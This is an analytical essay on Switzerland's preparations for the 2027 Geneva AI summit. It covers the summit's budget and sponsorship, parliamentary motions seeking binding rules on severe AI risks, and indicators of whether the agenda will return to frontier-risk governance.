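*Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (UVEK and EDA, 2026) explains why officials thought Switzerland should host the summit. The communications and foreign ministries drafted this set of papers in 2025 and later released it under the country's transparency law. Officials wanted to present Switzerland as a strong place to develop AI and to persuade smaller Swiss companies to use more of it. They thought the Paris summit had given France a similar boost. In a letter to possible sponsors, the two ministers in charge described legal certainty and stability as Swiss values that fair AI governance depends on. Those values are also reasons for a company to do business in Switzerland, so "trust" in the summit's theme has a commercial meaning as well as an ethical one.

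The ministries were also worried about the future of "international Geneva", the city's many UN agencies and other international bodies. According to the drafts, UN headquarters was trying to move parts of its digital policy, including AI governance, to New York. Governments in the Gulf and elsewhere in Europe were trying to attract international organisations to their own cities, and American policy was shrinking centres like Geneva. The drafts don't name any Gulf state, but the host of the 2028 summit, the United Arab Emirates, is in the Gulf.

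Human rights were another reason to choose Geneva, the historic centre of the laws of war. Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), a notice from the country's business promotion agency, mentioned human rights alongside Switzerland's appeal as an innovation hub. The ministries listed discrimination, opaque decisions, misuse of personal data and unequal access to computing power as harms. These are much closer to the concerns of the Paris and New Delhi summits than to those of Bletchley Park. The drafts mention the security risks that worried Sunak as having been prominent "at that time", and do not propose them for Geneva.

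The government also prefers to regulate AI lightly. It will ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but will not adopt the EU's AI Act directly, according to datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*. Burkhalter's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* explains that the Swiss rules will apply mainly to public bodies and that most changes will be sector-specific. The government planned to have a draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026. In July, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the summit, supported international rules but wanted as lean a framework as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026).

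#### A small budget and its sponsors

In December 2025, the ministries budgeted about 5 million francs for the summit. They estimated that Britain had spent 43 million on its summit and France 11 million. To avoid several million francs in extra security and protocol costs, they proposed a meeting of ministers instead of heads of government, although they expected it to attract less attention. That plan may have changed. Digital Watch reported that the Swiss president told the New Delhi summit that Geneva was ready to welcome global leaders.

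The budget included 85,000 francs for the meetings of about five working groups and 575,000 for communication and publicity. This comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the salaries of the officials who would do most of the preparation. The choice of exhibition areas is probably more informative. There was one for the Swiss AI industry, one for culture and society, and one for humanitarian and development uses, but none for safety.

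By then, outside partners, including companies, foundations, universities and cantons (the Swiss regions), had promised 2.5 million francs, about half of the budget. A list of sponsor benefits offered a place on a panel in the official programme to anyone who paid at least 250,000 francs. In August 2026, the government said that financial contributions would not influence the summit's "strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". The government could keep that promise and still sell the places if officials chose the topics, but sponsors would have some influence over what the audience hears.

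### Two motions in parliament

Members of the Swiss parliament can propose a motion instructing the government to act. The motion becomes binding only if both chambers pass it. Before they vote, the government recommends accepting or rejecting it. When Swiss newspapers report that the government has "rejected" a motion, they mean it has advised parliament to vote against it.

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signers filed a motion titled "International rules for severe AI risks" in the autumn session of 2026. They want the government to use the Geneva summit to start an international process towards the most ambitious legally binding agreement possible on controlling severe risks from especially powerful AI. On 13 November, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the government opposed the motion but shared some of the concern behind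 it.

*Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported on 2 October that members of all the parliamentary groups wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit. In a column on 25 November, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Green member of parliament Gerhard Andrey (2026) described a motion from all the groups that calls for an ambitious summit and the money for it. He wants the summit to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, along with standards and independent testing. He wrote that the government had hesitated at first but now recommended accepting the motion.

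The two November reports are therefore almost certainly about different motions, and the government did not reverse its position in twelve days. Its answers are consistent if it is willing to give severe risks more attention and spend more on the summit, but does not want parliament to commit it to seeking a treaty. Andrey helped to bring the motion he describes, so he has some reason to present the government's answer as a success. Supporting a motion with general demands also leaves ministers a lot of freedom, because it is much harder to show that a government has lacked ambition than that it has failed to start treaty talks.

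*Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (Inside IT, 2026) reported that 30 members of parliament from both chambers founded a group on AI in October, in time for the summit and the consultation on the new Swiss rules. The two chambers may not both have voted on the motions before most of the summit's programme is fixed. Pressure from parliament could matter more than the votes, since the government can change the programme without waiting for them.

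### A broad theme or rules on extreme risks

The government argues that innovation and trust support each other. In a speech published by the Swiss environment office (BAFU), a government speaker told AI for Good, a yearly UN technology event in Geneva, that responsible innovation and technological progress "are not competing objectives". The ministries also made a practical argument in December 2025, writing that AI was changing so fast that any topics they chose then would probably be out of date within months. The Swiss Federal Council's communications office still describes the two priorities as open to new developments.

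Swiss officials also had good reason to choose a broad theme that excluded nobody, because they had many people to satisfy in preparing the summit. Rösti told a UN meeting in July that AI governance needed a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Federal offices and outside groups had already suggested more than 80 topics by the end of 2025. Other suggestions came from a roundtable that two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarised the roundtable for a consultation meeting in Bern.

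Switzerland also wants to be a bridge-builder, which is hard if a major power stays away. If the Swiss announced that Geneva was the start of treaty talks, the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, might send a junior delegation or none at all. A treaty on the most capable systems would then leave out the country where most of their developers are based. The risk of losing the United States is a better argument for a broad theme than the claim that innovation and trust never conflict. A hospital will pay for a system it can trust, but a company that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a competitor.

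Andrey argues that trust has to come first. He points out that international arrangements already exist for nuclear power, large banks and dangerous chemical and biological materials, while AI companies still do most of the testing of their own models. He wants Geneva to become the place where countries negotiate rules for the largest AI risks, as Basel has been for banks for more than 50 years. The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until its members put them into national law. Governments might get around American objections in a similar way, by starting with shared standards for testing AI, which would commit the United States to less than the binding agreement De Ventura wants.

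However, an AI version of the Basel rules would first need better tests, because there is no agreement on how to measure dangerous AI capabilities, whereas banking supervisors agree fairly well on how to measure a bank's capital. That is a good reason to invest in testing, as Andrey proposes. His plan would also benefit Switzerland. He wants a Swiss cybersecurity institute to become a testing body whose findings are recognized internationally, and a "CERN for AI" to which the country would contribute its open language model, Apertus, and its Alps supercomputer. Britain had similar hopes when it hosted the 2023 summit.

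De Ventura's motion is more realistic than it may sound, because it would require the government to start a process, not to finish a treaty in two days. Switzerland would also have some international support. In September, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of the most capable systems, according to *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026), and Britain wants the G20 to agree on human control of AI. Rules that cover only the most capable systems would place few direct burdens on Swiss companies, so the government's preference for light regulation at home is not a strong reason to oppose them. However, a binding treaty could still set a precedent the government dislikes.

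The Fondation pour Genève (2026), which promotes the city's international role, argued in a newsletter that the summit should instead take up military AI. Geneva already hosts expert talks on autonomous weapons, so the relevant specialists already meet there. But earlier summits kept to civil uses, and this would be the largest change of subject since the series began. It would also put severe harm back on the agenda, in a form that governments find especially hard to discuss together.

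### What Geneva takes from earlier summits

The phrase "prosperity and progress for all" resembles the language of the New Delhi summit. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who works on AI policy, invoked India's "people, progress, planet" in a speech there and said AI should benefit everyone, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Switzerland had also helped lead India's working group on inclusion. The ministries' drafts present this partly as a way to win India's support for the Swiss bid, so it isn't strong evidence that inclusion will dominate in Geneva.

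The planned format also follows Paris and New Delhi. The ministries wanted working groups, a national showcase and a week of events around a two-day core, with more than 10,000 people taking part. The catering budget for the core summit covers only about 2,200 of them. To save money, the ministries wanted to hold the summit next to AI for Good, which is mostly about the benefits of the technology.

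Geneva's mix of subjects, though, is most like that of Seoul, where the hosts put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. One official Swiss priority includes the word "safe", which the New Delhi declaration left out. But that priority is the safe *use* of AI, while the Seoul commitments also covered what companies develop. The wording may just be loose, but if officials take it literally, they could spend the whole session on hospitals and public offices and never ask a frontier developer when it would stop developing a model.

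A ministerial meeting might help with the summits' original subject, as one did in Seoul. That would depend on which ministers came, since digital economy ministers may know little about biological weapons.

### Signs to watch for

Hosts show their priorities in how they allot time, choose speakers and plan follow-up. The table lists the signs that would point in each direction. "Continuity" means a summit much like New Delhi, with safety as one of several subjects.

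| Decision | Continuity | Further drift | Return to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working groups | One of about five covers safe or trusted AI | None covers safety, or a new subject such as military AI takes the lead | One works on severe risks, with members from the United States, China or Britain |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts discuss it at a side event | The programme leaves it out | Ministers discuss its findings in a main session |
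| Companies | They make voluntary promises on new subjects | They mainly announce products and investments | They report on their Seoul commitments, and Mistral and Z.ai have to explain their missing frameworks |
| Independent testing | Governments share tools for checking everyday systems | Switzerland mainly promotes its own testing industry | Governments agree on tests for dangerous capabilities and on what follows a bad result |
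| Declaration | It mentions trust or security but no severe harm | It is mostly about growth and adoption | It names misuse and loss of control |
| Next step | Voluntary projects continue | Governments agree on nothing beyond the summit | Governments start talks on thresholds or binding rules, with a deadline |

The working groups should give the earliest reliable evidence of the summit's agenda. The ministries planned to start work on the programme with these groups in September 2026, and expected the groups to produce declarations or agreements before the summit. If no group has severe risks in its remit by early 2027, a late speech by Rösti or Gianotti will probably not make up for the omission. The preparatory events that the Swiss call the "Road to Geneva" are weaker evidence, because outside groups can announce their own events.

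A panel on catastrophic risk could be a misleading sign, because it might attract attention without any government having to respond, much like Bengio's talks at the Paris side events. A deadline would be harder to ignore, but a new host can let one pass, as happened with the Seoul plan for risk thresholds. The Swiss could make that less likely by getting the Emirates to agree before June to put any unfinished work on severe risks on the 2028 programme.
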